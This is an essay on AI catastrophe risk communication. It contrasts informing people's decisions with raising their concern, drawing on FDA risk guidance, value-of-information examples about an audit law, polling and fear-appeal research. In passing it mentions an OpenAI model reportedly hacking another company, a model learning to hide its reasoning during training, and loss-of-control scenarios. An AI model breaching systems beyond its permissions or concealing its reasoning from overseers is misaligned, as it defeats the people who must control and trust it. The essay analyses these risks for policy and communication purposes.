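# Informing decisions versus raising concern in AI risk communication

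## The two aims and who pursues them

Risk communication means telling people about possible harms, and the benefits that come with them, when they have choices to make. Doctors do it when they explain a drug's side effects, and government agencies do it when they warn of floods or contaminated food. Researchers, campaigners, companies and governments now do it for AI catastrophe, meaning harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, so they cannot cite past cases the way a doctor can cite the results of a drug trial.

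People who communicate about AI catastrophe may aim to inform or to persuade. Informative communication helps an audience choose by its own values. It succeeds to the extent that people understand the issue and make decisions that fit their own goals. Persuasive communication moves an audience towards a belief, feeling or action that the communicator picked in advance, and it succeeds to the extent that attitudes move that way. In the AI case, that usually means more concern (how worried people say they are, not how likely they think the harm is) and more support for policies such as mandatory audits or a pause in development. Persuasion need not involve deception, since the writer of an accurate message may still want to push readers one way. Advocacy, which is open and organised persuasion for a policy or cause, is an ordinary part of politics.

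### Three documents on AI catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report* is a clear current example of the informative aim. Governments started the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say they aim to synthesise scientific evidence "to support informed policymaking", and make no specific policy recommendations. They describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

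The International AI Safety Report 2026 illustrates this method in its treatment of loss of control, which it defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judges that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The evidence on risks from future capabilities, according to the report, consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A minister could read this and decide to legislate, fund more research or wait, and any of those decisions would be consistent with the report's aim. The choice of topics still shapes what the minister sees. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which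 the 2025 edition covered.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a different purpose when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, it will kill everyone, and they want governments to agree on an international halt to its development. They would have failed with a reader who understood every argument in the book but still favoured building superhuman AI.

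The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after the news that an OpenAI model had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories from the leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the full text, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They want to be able to slow down later if necessary.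 The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they do not call for a stop or a pause. The letter still seeks a particular action, and the signatories will have succeeded if the US government takes it.

The argument that followed over the letter's wording shows how the two aims can conflict. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says the drafters were deliberately vague about the full scope of the threat so that people with quite different views of it could sign. He doubts that a blunter text would have attracted the same names. Soares objected to the vagueness. The letter opens with the statement that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares summarises expert opinion as ranging from some who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% to others who put it above 90%, and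 nobody could guess that from the opening sentence. He also complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets a reader picture today's security lapses while a signatory has human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and thinks the drafters chose correctly. Both men want readers to support action on AI, but the wording that gathered 1,224 signatures gave those readers no estimate of how large the danger is.

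One person can also pursue both aims. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the request for government action, and in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. He wants both an informed public and a particular policy, which are compatible as long as informed people favour that policy.

### Brewer's three goals

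People who communicate about health and product safety had to work out their aims long before AI became an issue. Members and consultants of the US Food and Drug Administration's Risk Communication Advisory Committee wrote the agency's guide for practitioners, *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011). In the introduction, Baruch Fischhoff, Noel Brewer and Julie Downs use "risk communication" for situations in which people need good information to make sound choices. They distinguish it from public relations by its commitment to accuracy and its avoidance of spin. On that definition, risk communication aims only to inform. Brewer takes a broader view in his own chapter, where he describes three goals.

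The simplest goal is to share information. The communicator puts the information out and has no further duty to make anyone understand it. Brewer's example is the leaflet in a packet of medicine, printed in very small type on paper folded half a dozen times. He thinks this is rarely what responsible communicators want, although he allows that a community meeting about a hazard can do some good even if people do not follow everything they hear. An AI company meets this goal by posting a long technical safety document on its website, whether or not anyone reads it.

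A more ambitious goal is to change beliefs. Brewer uses "beliefs" to cover knowledge, attitudes and opinions, though he notes that some social scientists distinguish between them. People might understand new facts, begin to feel at risk or, less helpfully, pick up errors. His example is the treatment of men with raised results on the PSA test, which is used to look for prostate cancer. Doctors did not know which treatment gave the best outcome, so each man's choice between surgery, radiation, another treatment and doing nothing depended on his values. To choose well, he had to know the risks and benefits of every option.

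The remaining goal is to change behaviour. During a recall of contaminated eggs, the FDA wanted consumers to avoid the eggs rather than weigh the pros and cons of eating them. Brewer reserves this goal for cases where the communicator knows the best course of action. He also warns that messages are often a weak way to change behaviour, and that bans, taxes and changed defaults can do more.

Much of the confusion over AI begins with the phrase "change beliefs". In the prostate example it means understanding more, but Brewer also uses it for persuading people that they are at risk, which means worrying more. Suppose a campaigner shows an audience a film about AI catastrophe, and a survey afterwards finds that their beliefs about AI risk have changed. The viewers may have learned what loss of control means and what evidence exists for it, or they may have become frightened without learning anything.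 Brewer advises evaluating this goal by assessing whether risk beliefs changed, and in his broad sense of the word, they would have changed in both cases.

Better understanding can even reduce worry. Someone who assumed that the chatbots of 2025 could already escape human control would understand more, and probably worry less, after reading what Bengio and colleagues concluded about those systems. But someone who had never heard that AI companies hope to automate AI research might learn this from "Pacing the Frontier" and worry more. Accurate information can raise or lower concern, depending partly on what people already believed, so a rise in concern is poor evidence that they have learned something.

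### Two tests of success

Definitions of successful risk communication have the same ambiguity. In the FDA guide, Brewer quotes two statements from *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. A message succeeds "to the extent that it contributes to the outcomes its sponsor desires" according to the first, and "only if it adequately informs the decision maker" according to the second. Brewer uses the first to argue that communicators should tie their goals to outcomes, and he presents informing the decision maker as the Council's recommended approach.

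A message can be judged by whether it informs its audience or by whether it achieves what its sponsor wanted. These tests are the same for a sponsor who only wants people to be informed, which is how Bengio and colleagues describe their own purpose, but they differ when the sponsor wants a particular result. An advertisement for a pause in AI development might win support because viewers come away wrongly thinking that scientists agree on a date for human extinction. The sponsor would have the desired outcome, but the viewers would be misinformed. A plain account of the evidence might leave half the audience supporting a pause and half opposing it, each half with reasons it can state. That audience would be well informed, but the sponsor might feel that the money was wasted.

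The two tests can be combined because they have different logical forms. "Only if" sets a condition that every successful communication must meet, while "to the extent that" is a matter of degree. A communicator could therefore consider only messages that give adequate information, then choose the one that most helps the sponsor's cause. This would allow honest advocacy and rule out misleading advertisements, however much support they win. But neither test helps with the hard part, which is deciding how much information is adequate.

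### From numbers to partnership

The history of risk communication helps explain why communicators so often mix the two aims. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes the field's first twenty years as a series of stages, each a strategy that practitioners hoped would be enough. Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the account personal and speculative because nobody had documented the history systematically.

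In Fischhoff's account, experts begin by getting the numbers right and see no need to talk to anyone. If the risk later becomes a public issue, people find the earlier silence suspicious. The experts then release the numbers, but most people can't use them in raw form, so the experts try to explain them. An audience used to confident experts may mistake honest uncertainty for evasion. Next, the experts compare the new risk with risks that people already accept, then argue that the technology is a good deal for those who live with it. When this also disappoints, they learn to treat people respectfully. Finally, they work with the public as partners, who may know things the experts don't, such as whether an evacuation plan would work in their own town. The last line of Fischhoff's table is "All of the above", as each stage builds on the ones before it.

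Fischhoff describes how promoters use risk comparisons to persuade. They typically tell people that a technology is no riskier than something they already do, and invite them to accept it for that reason. He argues that the comparison is a weak reason to accept the technology, because people also weigh benefits and may sensibly refuse a small risk that brings them no good. These promoters tried to make people less worried, whereas campaigners on AI catastrophe try to make people more worried. Fischhoff leaves room for that as well, writing that partnership helps to damp alarm over minor risks and also to "generate concern where it is warranted". The condition that concern be warranted matters a good deal for AI, because experts disagree about how much concern the evidence warrants. Fischhoff did not expect good communication to end disputes, and thought the best case was "fewer, but better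 conflicts".

Three decades later, Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In*, argue that practice has lagged behind. They observe that many practitioners still work mostly on getting the numbers right, passing them on and, to a limited extent, explaining them. They also say that practitioners and those who fund or commission their work still widely see the task as "correcting" public perceptions or "persuading" the public towards certain outcomes. They partly blame funding, because funders largely determine research goals and may want researchers to help with persuasion. They would move partnership from near the end of Fischhoff's list to second place. They accept persuasion in some cases, such as when it has a clear ethical rationale. Their article is a commentary based on their experience and the literature they cite, and they do not count how many practitioners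 hold the view they criticise.

Boholm (2019), in *Risk Communication as Government Agency Organizational Practice*, interviewed 23 officials at six Swedish national agencies, in fields that included food, chemicals and transport, and found little consensus on what risk communication is for. Thirteen named goals to do with behaviour or decisions, but some of them wanted to help people make free choices, while others wanted people to live more healthily or in a more climate-friendly way. Most of the 23 favoured informing people and leaving the decision to them, which is unexpected given Warren and Duckett's account. The sample is small, the agencies picked the interviewees, and Swedes place unusually high trust in their public institutions, so officials elsewhere may think differently.

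Of the 23 officials Boholm interviewed, 22 named an educational goal. Her educational category includes both spreading knowledge and influencing attitudes, so the figure doesn't show how many wanted the public to understand and how many wanted it to agree. Nine also spoke of managing emotions, by which they mainly meant preventing needless fear. Only one official directly questioned this, arguing that the public should take many risks more seriously and that people sometimes ought to be more worried. Campaigners on AI catastrophe start from the same position.

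## What it takes to inform a decision

Someone who wants to inform people starts with a choice those people face and works back to the facts that would help them make it, whereas someone who wants the public to worry more starts with the reaction they want to produce. Fischhoff and other decision scientists, who study how people make choices and how they could make better ones, have used the first approach to develop standards that a message can meet or fail.

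### Starting from the choice

Experts often don't start by asking what decisions people face. In *Baruch Fischhoff*, an interview by Fiona Fleck (2020), Fischhoff recalled how he entered the field in the 1970s. Companies promoting nuclear power and genetic engineering told him and his colleagues that people thought these technologies were too risky because they didn't understand them. The companies wanted psychologists to convince the public that the benefits were great and the risks low. Because they already knew what they wanted the public to conclude, they had little reason to ask what decisions the public faced.

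Fischhoff (2013), in *The sciences of science communication*, separates the scientific results that an audience needs to know from the many more that would be nice to know. Which results people need depends on the decisions they face. For example, an AI researcher may find it fascinating that a model learned to hide its reasoning during training, but a voter deciding on an audit law mainly needs to know whether auditors would detect such hiding.

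In *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, Fischhoff and Davis (2014) describe informative, or "nonpersuasive", communication as serving people's best interests as the people themselves define them. They sort decisions by the information each requires. People may be looking for a signal, such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane, or choosing among fixed options, such as medical treatments. They may also be learning how something works so that they can create their own options.

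Different decisions about AI require different information. A minister who may have to order a company to shut down a misbehaving system needs a signal to act, but doesn't need most of the theory behind it. A voter in a referendum on audits has two fixed options and needs to know what each would probably lead to. An official drafting the law has to create the options, so they need to know how companies train and test their models and where control could fail.

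Communicators can easily guess wrong about which decisions people face. Writing for SciDev.Net, a science news site, Fischhoff tells scientists to listen to people talk about their decisions until the scientists can paraphrase those decisions to the speakers' satisfaction, and only then to go through the science for the few facts their audience most needs. Telling people what they already know wastes their time and makes them less trusting.

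In *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, Raimi, Stern and Maki (2017) observe that most climate education teaches established facts and then checks people's beliefs against the scientific consensus. They propose seven other things that citizens should understand before choosing a policy, including that climate change will get worse if left unchecked, that nobody knows exactly where and when serious damage will occur, and that the activities causing it also benefit people. Some of these may lead people to favour cutting emissions, they note, while the uncertainties and trade-offs may have the opposite effect. A campaigner would be tempted to leave out those uncertainties and trade-offs, but Raimi, Stern and Maki do not see informing decisions as bringing the public into line with any policy agenda.

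Raimi and colleagues also ran two online studies in the United States to see whether analogies could teach these points. In the first, 400 adults read either a plain passage about climate change or one that compared it to a disease, a threatened house or a court case. In the pooled results of both studies, the analogies did not improve people's knowledge of climate facts, but the disease analogy helped readers, especially conservatives, recognise several of the points that matter for decisions. The effects were weak, and the researchers measured agreement with statements, which a reader can give without much understanding. Still, the results suggest that people can learn more of what matters for decisions without learning more climate facts.

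Drawing up such a list requires deciding which experts to consult. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017) argue in *Informing public perceptions about climate change* that an expert panel on a contested topic must include people with opposing views. For AI catastrophe, that would mean asking researchers who think it very unlikely as well as those who expect it. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin follow Brewer in accepting persuasion only where the same advice holds for everyone, such as an order to leave a flood zone.

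### The facts that would change choices

Brewer's chapter in the FDA guide left open how much information is adequate. Fischhoff answers with three tests in his chapter of the same guide. A message is adequate only if it contains the information people need for an effective decision, they can get at that information, and they understand what they get.

Fischhoff takes his test for what to tell people from the law on informed consent. Merz's *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine* (1991) describes informed consent as the legal form of each person's right to make decisions that affect their own well-being. People are supposed to weigh risks against benefits, which they can't do without knowing what these are. When Fischhoff wrote in 2011, about half of American states required doctors to tell patients whatever was material to their decision. The other states required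 doctors to disclose only what others in their specialty customarily did, which let the profession set its own standard.

Fischhoff adopts the patient's side of this. A message meets his materiality standard if it contains any information that might affect the choices of a significant fraction of its users. A material fact, then, is one that would change the choice of a significant share of the people who learned it. Benefits count as much as risks. (Whether a standard built for patients also suits voters, who choose for other people as well as themselves, is open to argument.)

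His main example is carotid endarterectomy, in which a surgeon clears a narrowed artery in the neck. The operation reduces the risk of stroke in suitable patients, but it has its own risks, including stroke. In a 1993 analysis, Merz, Fischhoff and two colleagues estimated, for each risk, how many patients would decline the operation if they knew about it.

| Risk of the operation | Estimated share of patients who would decline |
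|---|---|
| Death | 15% |
| Stroke | 5% |
| Facial paralysis | 3% |
| Heart attack | 1.1% |
| Lung damage | 0.9% |
| Headache | 0.8% |
| Repeat surgery | 0.4% |
| Tracheostomy (an opening cut in the windpipe) | 0.2% |
| Gastrointestinal upset | 0.09% |
| Broken teeth | 0.01% |

These figures come from a model of the decision, not from observing what patients did after hearing about each risk. Fischhoff writes of the share who "should" decline, given what the operation offers them. In the model, learning about the risk of death would change 1,500 times as many decisions as learning about the risk of broken teeth. The percentages for the bottom seven risks add up to 3.5%, which is less than the figure for stroke alone.

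Fischhoff concludes that a message covering death, stroke and facial paralysis would satisfy the standard for most patients. He would still disclose the other risks, because transparency matters for its own sake, but he would not let them distract from the three that determine most patients' decisions. A doctor who disclosed more by reading out all ten risks with equal emphasis might leave patients less informed.

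The same reasoning would change what many people put into messages about AI. The test ranks facts by the choices they would change, so a dull fact can rank above a frightening or surprising one. For someone deciding on an audit law, a vivid account of how a superhuman AI might kill everyone may matter less than whether the law covers models that a company uses only internally. Communicators can't tell which matters more without research. Merz and his colleagues had data on surgical complications, but no comparable data exist on AI catastrophe, so a ranking for AI would depend much more on judgement.

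Materiality also depends on whose choices count. If heart attacks mattered greatly to patients with special needs or no other source of information, a message with only the top three risks would serve those patients badly. Fischhoff notes that treating everyone equally is also a policy choice.

What informs a decision also depends on what people already know. The FDA guide describes a study in which Julie Downs, Fischhoff and a colleague interviewed first-time mothers about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. All of the mothers mentioned that the vaccine protects a child from disease, so repeating it would have told them little. None mentioned the research that health authorities do to keep vaccines safe, although some worried about bad reactions. The researchers then checked the messages in circulation and found that vaccine sceptics addressed the issues the mothers cared about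 better than public health officials did. Being accurate did not help the officials here, because they had not set out their view of the vaccine's safety. AI researchers who answer only the questions that interest them could lose an audience in the same way.

People often need probabilities to make a decision but aren't given them. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), Fischhoff describes a survey from October 2005, when experts feared that H5N1 bird flu would cause a pandemic. He and his colleagues asked how likely the virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts put the chance at around 10%, and a minority put it higher. A group of technology experts, whom Fischhoff calls as smart a lay audience as one could imagine, gave higher figures than most of the health experts. He thinks they had probably seen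 how concerned the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high.

The health experts expected the disease to kill about 15% of those who caught it, and Fischhoff argues that at that rate, a 10% chance is plenty of reason for concern. But he did not find the 10% figure anywhere in the extensive press coverage. Readers had to infer the odds from the tone, and when no pandemic came, some may have felt that the officials had raised a false alarm. Readers of "Pacing the Frontier", which gives no estimate of the danger, are in much the same position as those technology experts.

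### Getting the facts to people

Material facts help people only if they reach them. A message meets Fischhoff's standard for access if it puts most users within a chosen number of steps of the information they need, given how they normally look for it. He doesn't specify the number. A step might be a newspaper, a friend who follows the issue, or a doctor who passes on advice.

People may never come across a message. In the vaccine study, the search terms that mothers used were more likely to lead them to sceptics' websites than to those of the vaccine's supporters. People may also receive a message but miss what matters in it. The FDA guide reports that most American consumers receive an information sheet with their prescriptions, but few can find what they need on it, or even try.

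A study of paint stripper labels shows how much layout alone can affect what readers learn. Some strippers contain methylene chloride, which probably causes cancer, and people can protect themselves by ventilating the room. Researchers took the labels of six products and estimated how much vapour a person would inhale if they read the label in a particular way and followed the instructions they saw. Someone who read only the first five items would learn far more useful information from one of the labels than from any of the others.

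Many readers will treat a long report on AI in the same way. A minister who reads only the opening pages will miss a finding in an appendix, however carefully the experts worded it. However, Fischhoff allows that a trusted intermediary may sometimes serve people better than direct contact, and some people would rather leave the decision to somebody else. In a study that Brewer cites, one in eight women with breast cancer wanted little or no part in deciding whether to have chemotherapy. A citizen may likewise prefer to rely on a party or an organisation that has looked into AI, in which case that group needs the details more than the citizen does.

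### Understanding them well enough to use them

People who have the facts also need to understand them well enough to use them. A message meets Fischhoff's standard for comprehension if most users can extract enough information from it to make sound choices. Researchers can test this by comparing the choices of people who saw the message with the choices that fully informed people would make. Asking readers whether the message was clear isn't enough, because people can be confident they understood it when they didn't.

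Experts, like laypeople, can interpret the same ordinary words differently. In the article on uncertainty, Fischhoff retells a story from Sherman Kent, whom he calls the father of intelligence analysis. A 1951 estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from a 20% to an 80% chance. Readers who are told that AI catastrophe is a "serious risk" could interpret the phrase just as differently.

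Technical phrases have similar problems. Engineers use "100-year flood" to mean a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, but Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin report that people take it to mean one that comes at fairly regular intervals. A homeowner who had a flood last year might then conclude that the next one is a century away. Readers also tend to take "very likely" in climate reports as weaker than the scientists intended. A table of definitions helps little unless the number also appears right next to the words.

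Because this standard is based on people's choices, a confusing message can occasionally meet it. Fischhoff and Sara Eggers studied a court-imposed disclaimer telling buyers of dietary supplements that the FDA had not approved the product. Some readers thought the FDA disliked alternative medicine and would never approve any supplement. Others decided that the product must be so effective that the FDA had tolerated its side effects. But the disclaimer appeared to do no harm to men considering saw palmetto, a herb that may ease the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. The only major risk was that they would take the herb while a serious illness went untreated, and none of them trusted it enough to keep taking it for long. It would be rash to assume that confusing messages about AI will be as harmless.

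These tests all require judgement, because each contains a word such as "most" or "significant" whose threshold research can't set. Social scientists can measure how many people a message leaves uninformed, but someone in charge has to decide whether that is too many. One government might accept an account of AI risk that only half the public understands, if every legislator understands it, and another might reasonably reject it.

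### What a piece of news is worth

The value of a fact depends on how much it would improve people's choices, as well as on how many choices it would change. According to the FDA guide, learning about the risk of broken teeth would lead only a few patients to decline the operation. Those patients stood to gain little from it anyway, so they would lose little by not knowing. Another fact might change equally few decisions but be far more important to disclose, because it would spare each of those people a disaster.

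Value-of-information analysis, a standard method in decision theory, takes account of both. It gives each outcome a utility, which is a score for how good the outcome is by the chooser's own values. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible scores, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula is:

**Value of information = expected utility of choosing after learning − expected utility of the best choice made without learning**

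To work out the expected utility of choosing after learning, one lists everything the person might learn, finds the best choice in each case, and averages the expected utilities of those choices, weighted by how likely each case is.

In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a voter must back or oppose a law that would force AI companies to accept safety audits. Backing the law scores +10 if the law averts serious harm. It scores −2 if the law averts nothing, because the audits cost money and slow down useful products. Opposing the law scores 0. The scores apply only if this voter's choice decides whether the law passes, which a single vote almost never does.

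If *p* is the chance that the law averts serious harm, backing it has an expected utility of 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 1/6, or about 0.17. This voter initially puts *p* at 0.10, so backing the law has an expected utility of −0.8. Opposing it has a utility of 0 and is the better choice.

Now suppose a news story could raise the voter's estimate to 0.15 at most. The voter might read it with great interest and worry more afterwards, but would still oppose the law, so the story has no value for this decision.

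A second story reports whether a trial of the audits found dangerous faults that the companies had missed. The voter thinks there is a 20% chance that it did, which would raise the estimate to 0.42, and an 80% chance that it did not, which would lower the estimate to 0.02. The voter would still oppose the law at 0.02, with an expected utility of 0, but would back it at 0.42, with an expected utility of 12 × 0.42 − 2, or 3.04. Choosing after reading the story therefore has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3.04, or about 0.61. Without the story it would be 0, so the story is worth about 0.61. Knowing for certain whether the law would avert harm would be worth 1, so the story is worth about three-fifths as much as certainty.

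The figures also show how persuasion without evidence can harm the voter. Suppose a film uses ominous music and frightening images, but no evidence, to raise the voter's estimate from 0.10 to 0.30. The voter now thinks that backing the law is worth 1.6, and backs it. But the film hasn't made the law any more useful, so the expected value of backing it, on the available evidence, is still −0.8, and the voter would have done better not to see the film.

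A campaigner might reply that 0.10 was too low. That may be true, but if there is evidence for a higher figure, the campaigner can show it to the voter. The reply is stronger when people would ignore the evidence or not understand it, and then the question is whether a good result can excuse the method.

The probability in this example is the chance that the law averts serious harm, not the chance of the harm itself. Suppose one voter thinks there is a 50% chance of serious harm without the law, and that the law would prevent it one time in five. The chance that the law averts harm is then 0.10, so this voter should oppose it. Another voter thinks the chance of harm is only 20%, but that the law would prevent it nine times in ten. The chance is then 0.18, which is just enough to justify backing the law, even though this voter thinks harm is less likely. Messages about AI catastrophe leave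 out half of what these voters need when they dwell on the size of the danger and include little about whether the proposed remedy would work.

Full information would not make everyone agree, either. *Communicating Uncertainty*, a set of workshop slides (Fischhoff, 2014), divides an informed decision into understanding facts (what might follow from each choice) and understanding values (which trade-offs are best). Two perfectly informed voters could both put the chance that the law averts harm at 0.25 and still disagree. One has the scores above and should back the law. The other cares more about lost innovation and scores a useless law at −5 instead of −2, so that voter needs a chance above one in three and should oppose it.

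### What good information does to concern

In the audit example, the second story is valuable whatever the trial finds, and four times out of five the finding is reassuring. If the trial found no missed faults, the voter should become less hopeful about the law and might also become less worried about AI. A communicator who judged the story by whether it raised concern would usually count it as a failure.

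Reassuring news can even be the only news that would change a decision. Suppose another voter has good reasons for an initial estimate of 0.30 and plans to back the law, with an expected utility of 1.6. A new study is equally likely to raise the estimate to 0.55 or lower it to 0.05. The higher estimate wouldn't change the voter's plan, but the lower one would keep the voter from supporting a law that is probably useless. That possibility accounts for all of the study's value, which is 0.7. If a campaign published the study only when the result was alarming, the study would be worth nothing to this voter.

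In each case, the voter's possible final estimates, weighted by how likely they are, average out to the estimate the voter began with. For the trial of the audits, 0.2 × 0.42 plus 0.8 × 0.02 comes to 0.10. People who interpret evidence correctly can't expect beforehand that it will move their estimate in a particular direction, because if they could, they should have moved it already. Communicators can't honestly promise a rise in concern before they find out what the evidence shows, though once they have seen it, they may know very well that an honest summary will alarm people.

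Good information can raise or lower concern about AI, but it can also change a decision without changing how dangerous anyone thinks AI is. Take the voter who puts the chance of serious harm at 50% but thinks audits would prevent it only one time in five. Good evidence that audits would prevent it four times in five would raise the chance that the law averts harm from 10% to 40%, and the voter should switch to backing the law. A survey of how likely people think an AI catastrophe is might show no change.

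### When there is nothing to decide

All these standards assume that the audience can act on what it learns. The FDA guide includes a case where it couldn't, involving Cryptosporidium, a parasite that sometimes gets into drinking water and is especially dangerous to people with weak immune systems. Elizabeth Casman, Fischhoff and their colleagues modelled how a warning would travel from the water company to the public. Detection is so slow that a notice telling people to boil their water would reach the most vulnerable too late to help them. Fischhoff concludes that such notices have no test of comprehension, since nothing in them could help people protect themselves. He suggests that officials might do better to spend the money on bottled water for the people at risk.

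The value of information is zero under the formula when someone has only one option, because they will take it whatever they learn. Telling a person that superhuman AI may kill everyone does not inform a decision if they have no way to affect whether that happens, even if the message is correct and frightens them.

Most audiences for AI risk communication have some decision to make, though it may be small. They can vote, write to a representative, give money or choose where to work. Each of these decisions calls for different facts, so the communicator has to pick a decision before picking the facts. For example, a student deciding whether to take a job at an AI company may need to know how much its safety staff can influence what it releases, but that would be of little use to someone voting on audits.

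The formula starts from a list of options, so it is less help with the people whom Fischhoff and Davis describe as learning to create options. Someone who learned in detail how companies might lose control of their systems could think of a safeguard that nobody had yet proposed. Nobody could have calculated the value of that knowledge in advance.

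## What it means to raise concern, and which AI messages do it

People who want to raise concern about AI catastrophe usually want the public to hear of the danger, think it likely, worry about it, support laws against it, and push politicians to pass those laws. A message can produce one of these results without the others, so campaigners who measure only one can easily misjudge what they have achieved.

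### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The person has heard of the risk | "Have you heard anyone say that AI could cause human extinction?" |
| Perceived likelihood | How probable the person thinks the harm is | "What is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next ten years?" |
| Concern | How worried the person says they are | "How worried are you about an AI catastrophe?" |
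| Policy support | Whether the person approves of a specific measure | "Should the law require safety audits?" |
| Action | What the person does about it | Counting signatures, letters, donations or votes |

Awareness of AI risk guarantees very little, because someone may know about extinction from AI only as the plot of a film or as a prediction that a newspaper columnist made fun of.

People can also be concerned about something they consider unlikely, as nervous flyers are when they know that planes rarely crash. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and research in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. People can also be concerned about AI but care more about other things in their lives, and many seem to worry about AI when a pollster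 brings it up, then return to those other concerns. The Seismic Foundation, where two of these researchers work, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

A mildly worded question can make a belief look stronger than it is. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the polling group Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio before the November 2026 elections. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, 60% to 65% of respondents in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. But someone who put the chance at 1% over the next two centuries could also agree with that statement.

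People can support a policy without worrying about the risk its backers have in mind. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups that the American message-testing firm held in July and August. In the first round, participants supported six policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The policies included a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis and government testing of AI systems. A parent might want those policies because of what chatbots do to children, and someone else might want them because they distrust technology companies.

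Policy support doesn't always lead to action, either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good), cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Meanwhile, the US federal government removed barriers for the industry. People give up nothing by telling a pollster they favour a law, and politicians know that few will change their vote over it.

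### Why a frightened audience may do nothing

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether fear leads people to act, mostly in health campaigns. They call a message a fear appeal if it tries to frighten people by emphasising the harm they will suffer unless they follow its advice. According to an early theory, fear motivates people up to a point, after which they protect themselves by avoiding the message or finding fault with it. According to another, more fear always produces more change.

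In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which became one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals. In this model, people first judge how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If they feel threatened, they consider whether they can carry out the recommended action (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy). *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes two possible reactions. People who think they can avert the threat try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends, while others try to control their fear by resisting the message.

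A smoker who is frightened by a picture of a diseased lung has a good reason to try to quit if she believes that she can and that quitting will protect her. In that case, her fear makes her safer. If she has already failed to quit five times, the same fear may lead her to turn the page and decide that such pictures are exaggerated, which makes her no safer.

Response efficacy is especially hard to establish for AI catastrophe. Quitting protects a smoker whatever anyone else does, but signing a petition for audits protects the signer only if enough other people sign, the government responds, and the resulting law prevents the harm. Someone could therefore find signing easy and still see no point in it. A communicator who wants to inform voters would tell them how likely the law is to prevent harm, even if the odds were discouraging, whereas a campaigner following fear-appeal theory needs only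 to convince them that the remedy works.

The best-known test of these theories is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. It covers 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). Each compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received none or a less frightening one, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

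Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on the three kinds of outcome combined. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect.

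Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would help, which gives campaigners a good reason to include a remedy. But fear appeals without such assurances did not backfire on average, which contradicts the claim that fear without a remedy drives people away. The results also don't support the common warning that frightening people will paralyse them, or the idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

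Severity and susceptibility had partly different effects. To raise susceptibility, one message in the studies told women that one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer, then added, "You also run that risk!" Messages that emphasised personal risk but not severity changed people's intentions and behaviour without improving their attitudes, while messages that emphasised both changed all three. Human extinction is about as severe as a harm can be, but people who read about it may still not feel that it will happen to them. They could come to agree that extinction from AI is an important subject and do nothing about it.

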